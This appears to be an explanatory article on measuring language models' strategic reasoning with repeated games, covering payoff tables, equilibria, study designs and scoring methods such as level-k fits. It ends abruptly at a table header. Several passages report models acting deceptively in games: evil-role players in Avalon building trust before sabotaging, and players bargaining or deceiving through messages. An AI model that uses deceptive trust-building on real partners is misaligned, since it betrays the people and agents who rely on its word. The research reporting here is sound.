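# Measuring strategic reasoning in language models with repeated games, private messages and advisers

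## Repeated games and how a language model plays one

In a repeated game, the same players play many times, so each can react to what the others did before. Game theorists have studied such games since the 1950s, largely to find out when self-interested players will cooperate. In the last few years, researchers have used them to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text by predicting how a given text continues. Two models, or a model and a simple hand-written program, play round after round, sometimes with public announcements, private conversations or an adviser. The researchers infer from the record how well a model reasons about the other player.

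Strategic reasoning matters in practice because language models increasingly act on people's behalf in situations where the result depends on how other people and models respond. A game with known payoffs lets researchers compare a model's moves with the calculated best ones, which ordinary conversation does not allow.

### One game and its vocabulary

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and payoffs, which are the points each player gets for every combination of actions. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice.

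| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Your points come first in each cell. The four payoffs are traditionally called the temptation (T = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma.

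A best response is the action with the highest payoff for a player, given what the others do. Defecting earns 5 points rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects, so it is the best response either way. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else, so nobody gains by changing alone. The only one in this game is mutual defection, which leaves each player with 1 point when both could have had 3. The game is a social dilemma because players who each pursue their own payoff all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

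A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor test of reasoning about others, because a player can find the best move without considering the other player. In Battle of the Sexes, the best move depends on what the other player does. A couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Each gets 3 points for an evening together at their own favourite, 2 for an evening together at the other's, and nothing if they go separately. Going to the football together is a Nash equilibrium, and so is going to the ballet together. Game theorists call this a coordination game because the players mainly need to match, and to match they must guess each other's choice. The level-k scale of reasoning depth grades players by how many layers of such guessing they do. Over many evenings, the obvious fair solution is to take turns, which gives each of them an average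 of 2.5 points per evening.

### What repetition changes

A round is one set of choices by all players, followed by payoffs. A match is a complete repeated game. Within a match, a player can answer defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation, and the other player can anticipate this, so the best move in one round depends on how the opponent will react in later rounds.

Researchers usually also require that 2R be greater than T + S. Otherwise the players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating. With the numbers above, taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

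A strategy is a rule that settles what to do after every possible history of earlier rounds. Four strategies come up constantly. Always cooperate and always defect do what their names suggest and ignore the history altogether, so in effect they are fixed scripts. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the opponent did in the round before. Grim trigger, or grim for short, cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects for the rest of the match. Here are the points that the strategy on the left collects in ten rounds against each of the four:

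| | vs always cooperate | vs always defect | vs tit for tat | vs grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| **Grim** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |

No strategy in the table is best in every column, and how well a strategy scores depends on which others are playing. Tit for tat became famous by winning two tournaments around 1980, for which the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a later tournament with a similar design in which tit for tat finished fourteenth out of fifty.

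The last two rows are identical. Tit for tat and grim behave differently only against an opponent who defects and then goes back to cooperating, and none of these four does that. A researcher who saw only these matches could not tell which of the two rules a player was following.

### A known last round

If both players know that a match will last exactly three rounds, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. In round 3, no later move can reward or punish anything, so the round is an ordinary one-off dilemma and both players defect. Both can work this out in round 2. Since round 3 will bring them 1 point each whatever they do now, they have no reason to cooperate in round 2 either, and the same reasoning applies to round 1. Each player finishes with 3 points instead of the 9 that steady cooperation would have brought. The argument works just as well for ten rounds or a hundred.

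The theorem assumes that both players are perfectly rational, that each knows the other is, that each knows the other knows it, and so on. If one player thinks there is even a small chance that the other won't defect in every round, cooperating for a while can be rational. Contrary to the theorem, people treat a long match of fixed length much like one with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds.

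So a model that cooperates early in a ten-round match has not necessarily made a mistake. Against tit for tat, for example, a player earns the highest possible total by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, when no round is left for tit for tat to defect in return. This earns 32 points, compared with 14 for always defecting.

### An uncertain last round

Experimenters can prevent backward induction by ending each match at random. After each round, another follows with probability δ (delta), which the players know. A match then lasts 1/(1−δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds when δ = 0.5 and ten when δ = 0.9.

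Suppose the opponent plays grim. A player who always cooperates can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ).

A player who defects now gets T once. Grim then defects for good, the best response to that is to defect as well, and the player can expect

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1−δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ). Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

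δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so it has no net gain once the player can expect at least one later round. At δ = 0.5, the expected number is exactly one. Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not change this, because the expected number of later rounds is the same from every round. Grim is also the harshest punishment, so if it cannot sustain cooperation, no milder strategy can.

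The formula omits the sucker's payoff S because its derivation assumes that the opponent starts out cooperating. A player who is unsure of that must also consider S. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives the threshold for a player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to play grim or always defect. For the payoffs used here, that threshold is 0.6.

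Their survey also shows that people cooperate more when δ is high enough to sustain mutual cooperation in theory, though many still defect. They pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants, most of whom played many matches in a row. By the seventh match, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round where δ was high enough, compared with 14% where it was not.

The gap was much smaller in the first match, 51% against 34%, because people had yet to learn from experience how much repetition mattered. This complicates comparisons with language models, which normally start each match with no record of previous ones. People's first matches may be the fairer comparison, though a model's training text will have included plenty about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

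### The loop

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and returns text, so an ordinary program has to run the game. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) follows the usual procedure. The program turns the payoff table into written rules, adds the history of the match so far and a question asking which move to make, and sends this prompt to the first model. It sends the second model the same text, written from the other player's side. After both models answer, the program looks up the payoffs, adds a line to each player's history and starts the next round.

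After three rounds a prompt might look like this:

```
You are playing a game with one other player. In each round you both
choose option F or option J at the same time.

If you both choose J, you each get 3 points.
If you both choose F, you each get 1 point.
If one chooses F and the other J, the one who chose F gets 5 points
and the one who chose J gets 0.

After every round there is a 90% chance of another round.
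Try to collect as many points as you can.

Round 1: you chose J, the other player chose J. You got 3 points.
Round 2: you chose J, the other player chose F. You got 0 points.
Round 3: you chose F, the other player chose J. You got 5 points.

This is round 4. Answer with one letter, F or J.
```

J is cooperation here and F is defection. The neutral letters keep the model from reacting to the words "cooperate" and "defect". The history rules out "always cooperate" and "always defect" for this player, but fits both tit for tat and grim. The next move will show which of the two fits, because a tit-for-tat player would play J now that the other player has returned to cooperation, while a grim player would keep playing F. An experimenter can create this situation to test which rule a model follows by programming the opponent to defect once.

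Each request to a model starts from nothing, so the model usually has access only to what the program puts back into the prompt. If a model wrote a paragraph in round 2 about luring the other player into trust, and the program saved only its move, the letter J, the model can't see that paragraph in round 3. It may or may not reconstruct the plan from the moves. Some experimenters do put earlier reasoning back into the prompt, so "memory" in their experiments includes past reasoning as well as past moves.

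### What the evaluator decides

Experimenters must set the horizon before the first round, which means deciding how long the match lasts and what the players know about its end. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses a fixed number of rounds that both players know in one setting and an arbitrary number in the other. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), each match ends after any round with a probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, so δ is 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a δ of 0.25 is below the threshold for mutual cooperation. These matches also stop at 30 rounds. Fewer than 5% would get that far even at δ = 0.9, but players who knew about the limit could in principle reason backwards from it.

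The same experiment also limits the history, showing its players at most the last 20 moves. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) shows the model only the last ten rounds of a thirty-round match, without telling it that thirty is the limit. A short window can hide important earlier moves. If a grim opponent switched to permanent defection in round 5, then by round 20 the visible record is the same as for an opponent who has always defected.

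The choice of opponent affects what a researcher can learn from the record of a game. A hand-written program is predictable, so the researcher can calculate the best response to it. Another language model is a more natural opponent, but each player's behaviour then depends partly on the other's.

An evaluator can also let the players talk. Game theorists call messages cheap talk when they don't affect the payoffs and don't bind anyone. In Battle of the Sexes, cheap talk can help the players coordinate. If one partner announces "football" and the other believes it, both do best by going to the football, so the speaker has no reason to lie. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player wants a promise to cooperate to be believed whether or not it is sincere, and still gets a higher payoff by defecting, so in theory the promise carries no information. Repetition makes the promise somewhat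 more credible, since the other player can punish a broken promise in the next round. The ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in *Skill Issue* (2026) has players exchange free-form messages before every choice, so they can bargain or deceive each other. Other designs restrict who can read which messages, or add an adviser, a person or model that recommends moves but does not make them.

The scoring rule needs care because it can change the game being played. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), the prompt sets the goal of maximizing one's own total, while in *Skill Issue* the player with the higher total wins. If only winning counts, 30 points each is no better than 10 points each, and a player who always defects can never fall behind. A model that always defects under that rule may therefore have understood it.

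Finally, the wording of the prompt may affect how a model plays. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* names tit for tat as a strategy to consider, so a model that plays tit for tat may only be following that suggestion. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, leaves both the name of the game and the prison story out of the prompt.

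Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such choices in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played ten rounds against each other, both with the same strategic persona, a short description of the character to play. Over 30 matches per version, the copies cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was in a plain format and 23.0% of the time when it was written more descriptively. The largest gap between persona formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2. Rewriting the history as a table or a narrative had much less effect. It changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points, and the differences for the other models were not statistically significant.

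## What the number of rounds, a known ending and memory do to play

Akata and colleagues first reported their matches in 2023 and published an expanded version in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. The players were OpenAI's GPT-4 and two of its predecessors, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Newer models have replaced them all, so the results describe how models of 2022 and 2023 played. In the 2023 version, the models had to answer with a single token, a short piece of text such as one letter, and could not write out their reasoning first.

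Each match lasted ten rounds, and the players knew it. The researchers tested many types of two-player, two-action games and scored each model by the share of the maximum possible payoff it earned. GPT-4 did best overall, with 85%. It scored 87% in games of the Prisoner's Dilemma type and 80% in the group that includes Battle of the Sexes. The researchers then examined the Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes move by move.

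### One defection in ten rounds

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defected against a cooperator scored 10 points and the cooperator scored 0. Each player scored 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. GPT-4 played against other models and against hand-written programs. One program was written to defect in round 1 and then cooperate in every later round, whatever GPT-4 did.

| GPT-4's opponent | Rounds in which GPT-4 defected | GPT-4's points |
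|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 of 10 | 80 |
| Always defect | 9 of 10 | 45 |
| Defect once, then cooperate | 9 of 10 | 90 |
| Another GPT-4 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

A grim player would have made the same moves. Tit for tat would have differed only against the program that defected once, returning to cooperation in round 3 and finishing with 74 points.

Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 unforgiving and selfish, but "unforgiving" fits its play better. Its nine defections against a program that never retaliates were the most profitable reply. But against the program that always cooperates, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points, when defecting throughout would have earned 100. A player trying to earn the most would have defected in round 10 at least.

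One sentence in the prompt changed this behaviour. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round 3. When they told it that the opponent would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. Renaming the options, reordering them or paying in dollars made little difference.

In Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 earned 10 points when both players chose its favourite option and 7 when both chose the other player's favourite. The other player, a program, alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the players' choices matched in only five of ten rounds and GPT-4 earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 if it had alternated as well.

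When asked to predict the program's next move, GPT-4 was right from round 5 onwards. When it only watched a match between two other players, its predictions were right from round 3. When the researchers then asked it to predict the program's move before making each of its own, GPT-4 began to take turns in round 5 and coordinated with the program in eight of ten rounds. A model can therefore predict another player correctly and still not use the prediction, so a bad score in a coordination game is weak evidence that the model failed to predict its partner's moves.

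The prediction step also helped when GPT-4 played people. In the 2025 version, 195 participants played ten rounds of each game against either plain GPT-4 or a version that predicted first. They were told that their opponent might be a person or an artificial agent. In Battle of the Sexes, participants matched the predicting version more often and scored higher. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but participants' scores did not change detectably. Participants also mistook the predicting version for a human more often.

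### Telling the players when the match ends

GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round of these matches or in response to different probabilities that the match would continue. Akata and colleagues suggest that it may have been unable to reason backwards from the end. Later models can, and in a simple game about war, a known ending completely changed how one model played.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same model choose each round between attacking and doing nothing. If anyone attacks, the match ends after that round. The outcomes rank as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with attacking as defection, but Chupilkin gave the players only the ranking, without points.

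Every match stopped after ten rounds if nobody had attacked by then. In the baseline, two players knew only that the number of rounds was unknown. Each of the other three conditions changed one thing. Chupilkin added a third player, told the players that there would be exactly ten rounds, or let them send public messages. There were 80 matches per condition, 20 for each of four models: GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5 Mini, and two that Chupilkin identifies only as Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Here is the percentage of matches that ended in war, worked out for each model from the overall rates and differences that Chupilkin reports:

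| | Baseline | Three players | Known ending | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| **Gemini** | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| **Sonnet** | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| **All models** | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

War broke out in every match with a known ending. All matches could last ten rounds, so the only difference was what the players knew. Sonnet accounts for 20 of the 28 additional wars, having gone from no wars to war in all 20 of its matches. The other models already went to war in most of their matches, so their totals could rise only slightly. Chupilkin tests whether any single model drives the results by leaving out each in turn. The order of the four conditions stays the same, but without Sonnet the effect of a known ending shrinks from 35 percentage points to 13.

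In the known-ending condition, the players argued backwards from the last round in 27.3% of their written explanations, compared with 1.2% in the baseline. This is some evidence that the models attacked because of the backward-induction argument. However, Chupilkin's answer format puts the action before the reasoning, so a model that follows that order writes its explanation after its move.

The argument is less clearly correct in this game, because an attack ends the match and stops both players from collecting points in later rounds. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, play continues after a defection. Suppose payoffs add up over the rounds and both players expect to attack in round 10. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, attacking a peaceful opponent in round 9 earns 5 points, while waiting earns 4, with 3 in round 9 and 1 in round 10. Attacking is better, and the same comparison applies in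 every earlier round.

With the payoffs that Akata and colleagues used, attacking in round 9 earns 10 points and waiting earns 8 + 5 = 13, so two rational players could stay at peace until the last round. In general, war from the start is the only rational outcome if T is greater than R + P. A ranking of the payoffs is not enough to show whether T is that large, and Chupilkin also gave the players no rule for adding payoffs up. One Gemini player nevertheless concluded that attacking from round 1 was the only strategy that survived backward induction. The player may have used the textbook argument without checking that it applied to this game.

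### Matches that end in round 1

An attack leaves the other player no round in which to respond, and most attacks came at once.

| | Matches that ended in war | Wars that began in round 1 | Average peaceful rounds before a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 52 of 80 | 51 | 0.02 |
| **Three players** | 65 of 80 | 59 | 0.48 |
| **Known ending** | 80 of 80 | 60 | 1.70 |
| **Public messages** | 34 of 80 | 33 | 0.03 |

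In the baseline, 51 matches lasted one round, 28 were peaceful for all ten rounds, and one ended in round 2. Most matches therefore had no repeated play, and in the rest every earlier move was the same, so we can't learn from them whether a model would retaliate, forgive or hold a grudge. The war rates mostly measure how a model opens a match under a given description of the game.

With public messages, the share of matches ending in war fell from 65% to 42.5%. Chupilkin attributes this drop to signalling, reciprocity and trust. But a message became visible only in the next round, and 33 of the 34 wars in matches with messages began in round 1, before anyone had read a message. The whole drop occurred in round 1, where wars fell from 51 to 33. After that, peace was about equally stable in both conditions, and war broke out in one of the 47 remaining matches with messages and one of the 29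 without.

Having a message channel made GPT-5 Mini and Gemini more peaceful, but the other player's messages can hardly have been the reason. Perhaps the prospect of talking later made peace look easier to keep. An experimenter could test the effect of the messages themselves by letting the players exchange one before the first move.

The messages still show what the models tried to do with them. One GPT-5 player promised never to attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND". Sonnet players congratulated each other on their partnership, and GPT-5 Mini mostly repeated that it would do nothing and asked the other player to do the same. GPT-5 openly argued for attacking in nearly half of its messages.

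Adding a third player makes war more frequent partly because one more player can start a war, even if nobody becomes more aggressive. If each GPT-5 Mini player attacks with a probability of 50%, independently of the others, two players go to war 75% of the time, which matches the baseline rate, and three do so 87.5% of the time. The observed rate with three players was 95%, which is only one or two more wars in 20 matches than this calculation predicts. The explanation fails for Sonnet. Two Sonnet players never went to war, so the same calculation predicts no wars among three, but there were wars in six of 20 matches.

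### Keeping or changing the partner

To test whether players sustain cooperation by reacting to each other, an experimenter has to let the match continue after a defection. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CoopEval* with six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B. They told the players that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and showed them the last three rounds.

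Every match ran for 15 rounds instead of ending at random. The researchers weighted each round's score by the chance that a randomly ending match would have got that far, so later rounds counted for less. This keeps a match from stopping after one round by chance. It also means that the first three rounds make up about half of the score.

The models played four social dilemmas. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a common pot, which grows by half and is then shared equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the seller who named it gets 2 points more and the other gets 2 points less, so each wants to undercut the other. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while the recipient decides whether to share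 the return.

The researchers compared repetition with three other ways of supporting cooperation:

- **Reputation:** players meet a randomly chosen partner each round and see how that partner played before. In a second version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had played.
- **Mediation:** players can hand their move to a mediator whose rule everyone knows. A good rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Unlike an adviser, the mediator makes the move.
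- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on their moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose that a defector must pay a cooperator 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting 1, whatever the other player does.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, the scaled payoff is also the weighted share of cooperative moves.

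| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One round only** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| **Reputation** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| **Reputation, longer record** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

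In a single round, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, but when they played many rounds with the same partner, they cooperated for most of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Repetition helped less in the public goods game, where players kept back about two thirds of what they could have contributed, so testing only the Prisoner's Dilemma would overestimate its effect. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the Prisoner's Dilemma may be easier because it is simple, or because the models' training text contains so much about it. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, before they had seen any other player defect.

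Some of the shortfall also comes from the mix of players. The researchers calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that scored best. In repeated games, the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99, even though the calculation changed only each model's share of the population and not how it played. So some models cooperate almost perfectly with each other, and pairings with the rest lower the average.

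Changing partners nearly halved the benefit of repetition. A player can no longer punish a defector in the next round and has to rely on strangers to do it. In theory this can work if the strangers can tell a punishment from an unprovoked defection. If Bob defected last round, he may have been exploiting a cooperator or punishing a defector, and only his partner's record shows which. The longer record includes this information, but the models did worse with it. Most of the gap comes from the trust game, where the average fell from 0.67 to 0.43.

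When partners changed, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round, which resembles tit for tat. They also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. This may mean that they did not reward cooperation, but the difference may also reflect a general decline in cooperation over the match, because partners have no record only in round 1.

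### Longer and shorter expected matches

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the probability of another round in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point a round and mutual cooperation gives 2. With a fixed partner, the average payoff stayed between 1.77 and 1.86 points a round at probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The models may still have taken the horizon into account, because all three probabilities lie above 0.5, the threshold for sustaining cooperation with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* is a sharper test because it goes down to a probability of 0.25.

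With changing partners and the shorter record, the average payoff fell from 1.54 when the probability of another round was 0.7 to 1.41 at 0.8 and 1.32 at 0.9. Tewolde and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a longer future should make cooperation more attractive. The scoring may explain part of the drop, because round 1 makes up about 30% of the score at 0.7 and about 10% at 0.9. If cooperation declines during a match, the same moves earn a higher average at 0.7. Comparing the models' moves round by round would show whether they played differently.

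### What the players remember

Akata and colleagues gave models the fullest ordinary record, with both players' moves and points from every round so far. Tewolde and colleagues showed only the last three rounds. Punishment can continue with such a short record, because each round of it adds new defections, but the record soon no longer shows who defected first.

The researchers also tried windows of two and four rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a fixed partner, the average payoffs were 1.85, 1.77 and 1.85 points for two, three and four rounds, with no trend. With changing partners, the shortest window gave the best results under both kinds of record, for example 1.54 points against 1.36 and 1.41 with the longer record. They suggest that models may handle long histories badly. But each pairing played only three times, and windows this short cannot show what a model would do with fifty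 rounds in its prompt.

Chupilkin gave each player only its own earlier moves, messages and written reasoning. A player could still infer the other player's moves, because the match continues only if nobody attacked. In most games, leaving those moves out would be a serious gap. The saved reasoning probably matters more than this omission. A player that writes in round 1 that it wants to build trust rereads that sentence in round 2, and may stay peaceful partly to be consistent with it.

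A summary can replace the record altogether. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), GPT-5 Mini players decide how much to produce and whether to attack their neighbours, and can declare their intentions first. In one condition, each player sees a compact history of how well every neighbour's actions matched its declarations. This summary saves space and directs the player's attention to broken promises. However, it measures honesty rather than friendliness, so a neighbour that announced an attack and carried it out would look as reliable as one that kept a promise of peace.

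In all of these designs, a player's memory covers a single match. People in laboratory experiments usually also remember earlier matches, and Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey shows how much they learn from them. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) lets language models remember earlier matches too. Five players, always under the same names, played 188 matches of *The Resistance: Avalon*, a game in which players choose teams for missions that a secretly assigned evil minority tries to sabotage. The roles changed at random between matches, and the players kept a record of each player's past roles and behavior.

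The players used these records in conversation. One said it was "wary of repeating last game's mistake of over-trusting early success". They also described the same player differently depending on its role, as straightforward when good and subtle when evil. Players with a high reputation received 46% more places on teams. Remembered behaviour may not be the reason, because a player who argues well might gain both a good reputation and more invitations in the current match. Erasing the records halfway through and letting the same players continue would separate the two explanations.

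The study also varied how much reasoning the models did before acting. With high reasoning effort, evil players let early missions succeed in 75% of matches, apparently to build trust before sabotaging later ones. With low effort, they did so in 36%. Memory may have had nothing to do with this difference, since building trust early helps evil players within a single match of Avalon.

Memory that carries over between matches also changes how researchers have to count observations. If players start each match with no memory of earlier ones, 188 matches give 188 independent observations. But if they remember, one early betrayal can influence every later match in the same series, so the whole series counts as a single independent observation. A study with many matches may therefore have only a few independent observations.

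## How strategic skill is scored

Akata and colleagues scored their models by points, Ye and colleagues by the share of cooperative moves, and Chupilkin by the share of matches that ended in war. Other researchers measure how close play comes to an equilibrium, how often a player wins, or how many steps of reasoning about the opponent would explain the player's moves. All these scores depend on the opponents as well as the player.

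### Points

Total payoff is the obvious score, since prompts usually ask the players to collect points. But a good reasoner can earn less than a bad one in the same match. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, give an example with two actions, A and B. It has the structure of the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can drive on (A) or swerve (B). The payoffs follow from the expected values in their text:

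| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose A** | −8, −8 | 5, 0 |
| **You choose B** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the first player chooses by coin flip every round and the second player knows it. For the second player, A earns −8 or 5 with equal probability, an average of −1.5, while B earns 0 or 1, an average of 0.5. So the second player always chooses B and averages 0.5 points a round. The first player then earns 5 or 1, an average of 3, which is six times the second player's average.

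The second player still did as well as possible in that position, where a coin-flipper would have averaged −0.5. Payoff is misleading here only because the two players faced different opponents, one a coin-flipper and the other a careful reasoner. It works better for comparing players who faced the same opponent.

In *CHBench*, six models from 2024 played 15 games against each other and against copies of themselves. When they saw no history, their average scores ranged from 2.05 points a round for Qwen-max to 2.27 for GPT-4o. Scores varied about four times as much by opponent, from an average of 1.69 points against Llama 3.1 70B to 2.62 against Qwen-max. Liu and colleagues conclude that payoff cannot measure strategic reasoning. But either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro earned the most against each of the six opponents, so payoff identifies the top models fairly consistently when all models face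 the same opponents.

### Cooperation rates and distance from equilibrium

A cooperation rate measures how often a player cooperated, but judging whether that was wise requires knowing the opponents. In a ten-round match, the same strategy, tit for tat, cooperates in every round against another tit-for-tat player but only in the first round against a player who always defects.

Distance from equilibrium compares a player's choices with those in a Nash equilibrium. In one equilibrium of the Chicken game above, both players choose A with a probability of 1/3. Either action then earns a player 2/3 of a point on average, so neither player gains by changing. The coin-flipper chooses A half the time, which is 1/6 away from this equilibrium. The player who always chooses B is 1/3 away, so the coin-flipper is the better player by this measure.

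The measure fails because an equilibrium strategy is a best response only if the opponent also plays the equilibrium. Against the coin-flipper, a player using the equilibrium strategy would lose 1/6 of a point a round, while one who always chose B would earn 0.5. The game also has two other equilibria, in which one player always chooses A and the other always chooses B, so the score depends on which equilibrium the evaluator picks. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that is likely enough to continue, two grim players, who cooperate throughout, are in equilibrium, and so are two players who always defect.

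### Estimating the depth of reasoning

Liu and colleagues try to get around the problem by using a model's moves, rather than its score, to estimate how deeply it reasons. Their 15 games include four classic types, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 11 randomly generated games. Ten games have two actions per player and five have three. Each pair of models played 30 rounds of every game and played the asymmetric games a second time with the roles swapped. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen-max and DeepSeek-V3.

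The researchers then fitted two models of human reasoning from behavioural economics to the moves. Both start with a level-0 player, who chooses every action with equal probability. In the level-k model, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Players above level 0 also make mistakes. A level-k player misses the best response with probability ε_k, the error rate. The probability that this player chooses action *a* is

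s_k(a) = (1 − ε_k) / (number of best responses), if *a* is a best response;

s_k(a) = ε_k / (number of other actions), if it is not.

In Chicken, a level-1 player chooses B, because B earns more against an opponent who flips a coin. A level-2 player expects the opponent to choose B, and so chooses A. A level-3 player expects A, and so chooses B if the error rates are small.

A real player need not stay at one level, so Liu and colleagues describe each language model as a mixture of levels 0 to 3. If α_k is the weight on level k, the probability of action *a* is

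s(a) = α₀s₀(a) + α₁s₁(a) + α₂s₂(a) + α₃s₃(a).

The weights add up to 1, and the model's score is its mean level, α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃.

In the Poisson model, a player at level k expects to meet a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the one just below. A single parameter, λ, sets the weight of every level:

f(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The formula in the paper omits the exponent k, evidently a misprint. The researchers rescale the weights in use so that they add up to 1. This version has no error rate.

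With λ = 1, levels 0 to 3 get shares of 37.5%, 37.5%, 18.75% and 6.25%, and the mean level is 0.94. In Chicken, a level-2 player expects to meet levels 0 and 1 equally often, and therefore expects its opponent to choose A in 25% of rounds. Choosing A earns an expected 0.25 × (−8) + 0.75 × 5 = 1.75 points and choosing B earns 0.75, so the player chooses A. A level-3 player expects its opponent to choose A in 40% of rounds. A is then worth −0.2 points and B 0.6, so this player chooses B. Over all four levels, the model predicts A in 37.5% of rounds.

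The final step is a maximum-likelihood fit, which finds the parameters that make the observed moves most probable. If the players' moves in round t are a_t and b_t, and the model gives them probabilities p(a_t) and q(b_t), the computer minimises

L = −Σ [log p(a_t) + log q(b_t)],

summed over all rounds. Liu and colleagues ran the search ten times from random starting values and kept the fit with the lowest L.

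### What the fit leaves out

The probabilities p and q are the same in every round, whatever happened before, so the order of the moves doesn't affect L. In a game with two actions, L depends on a player's 30 moves only through the share of rounds in which the player chose A.

Suppose two partners in Battle of the Sexes take turns perfectly, so they meet every evening and each chooses football half the time. The level-k model can explain that frequency equally well in two ways, neither of which includes taking turns. One is that both players are level 0 and choose at random, which gives a mean level of 0. The other is an even mixture of level 1, which chooses its own favourite, and level 2, which chooses the partner's, giving a mean level of 1.5.

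In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best response to any move, so levels 1, 2 and 3 all defect. The fit therefore has to treat cooperation as random choice or error, even if two tit-for-tat players are cooperating because each would punish a defection. Detecting such a strategy requires a fit whose probabilities depend on earlier moves.

### The effect of showing the history

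In the baseline condition, the prompt contained the rules and the round number but no history. In the memory condition, Liu and colleagues added both players' moves and points from all earlier rounds. The table shows mean levels and the points per round averaged over the six opponents.

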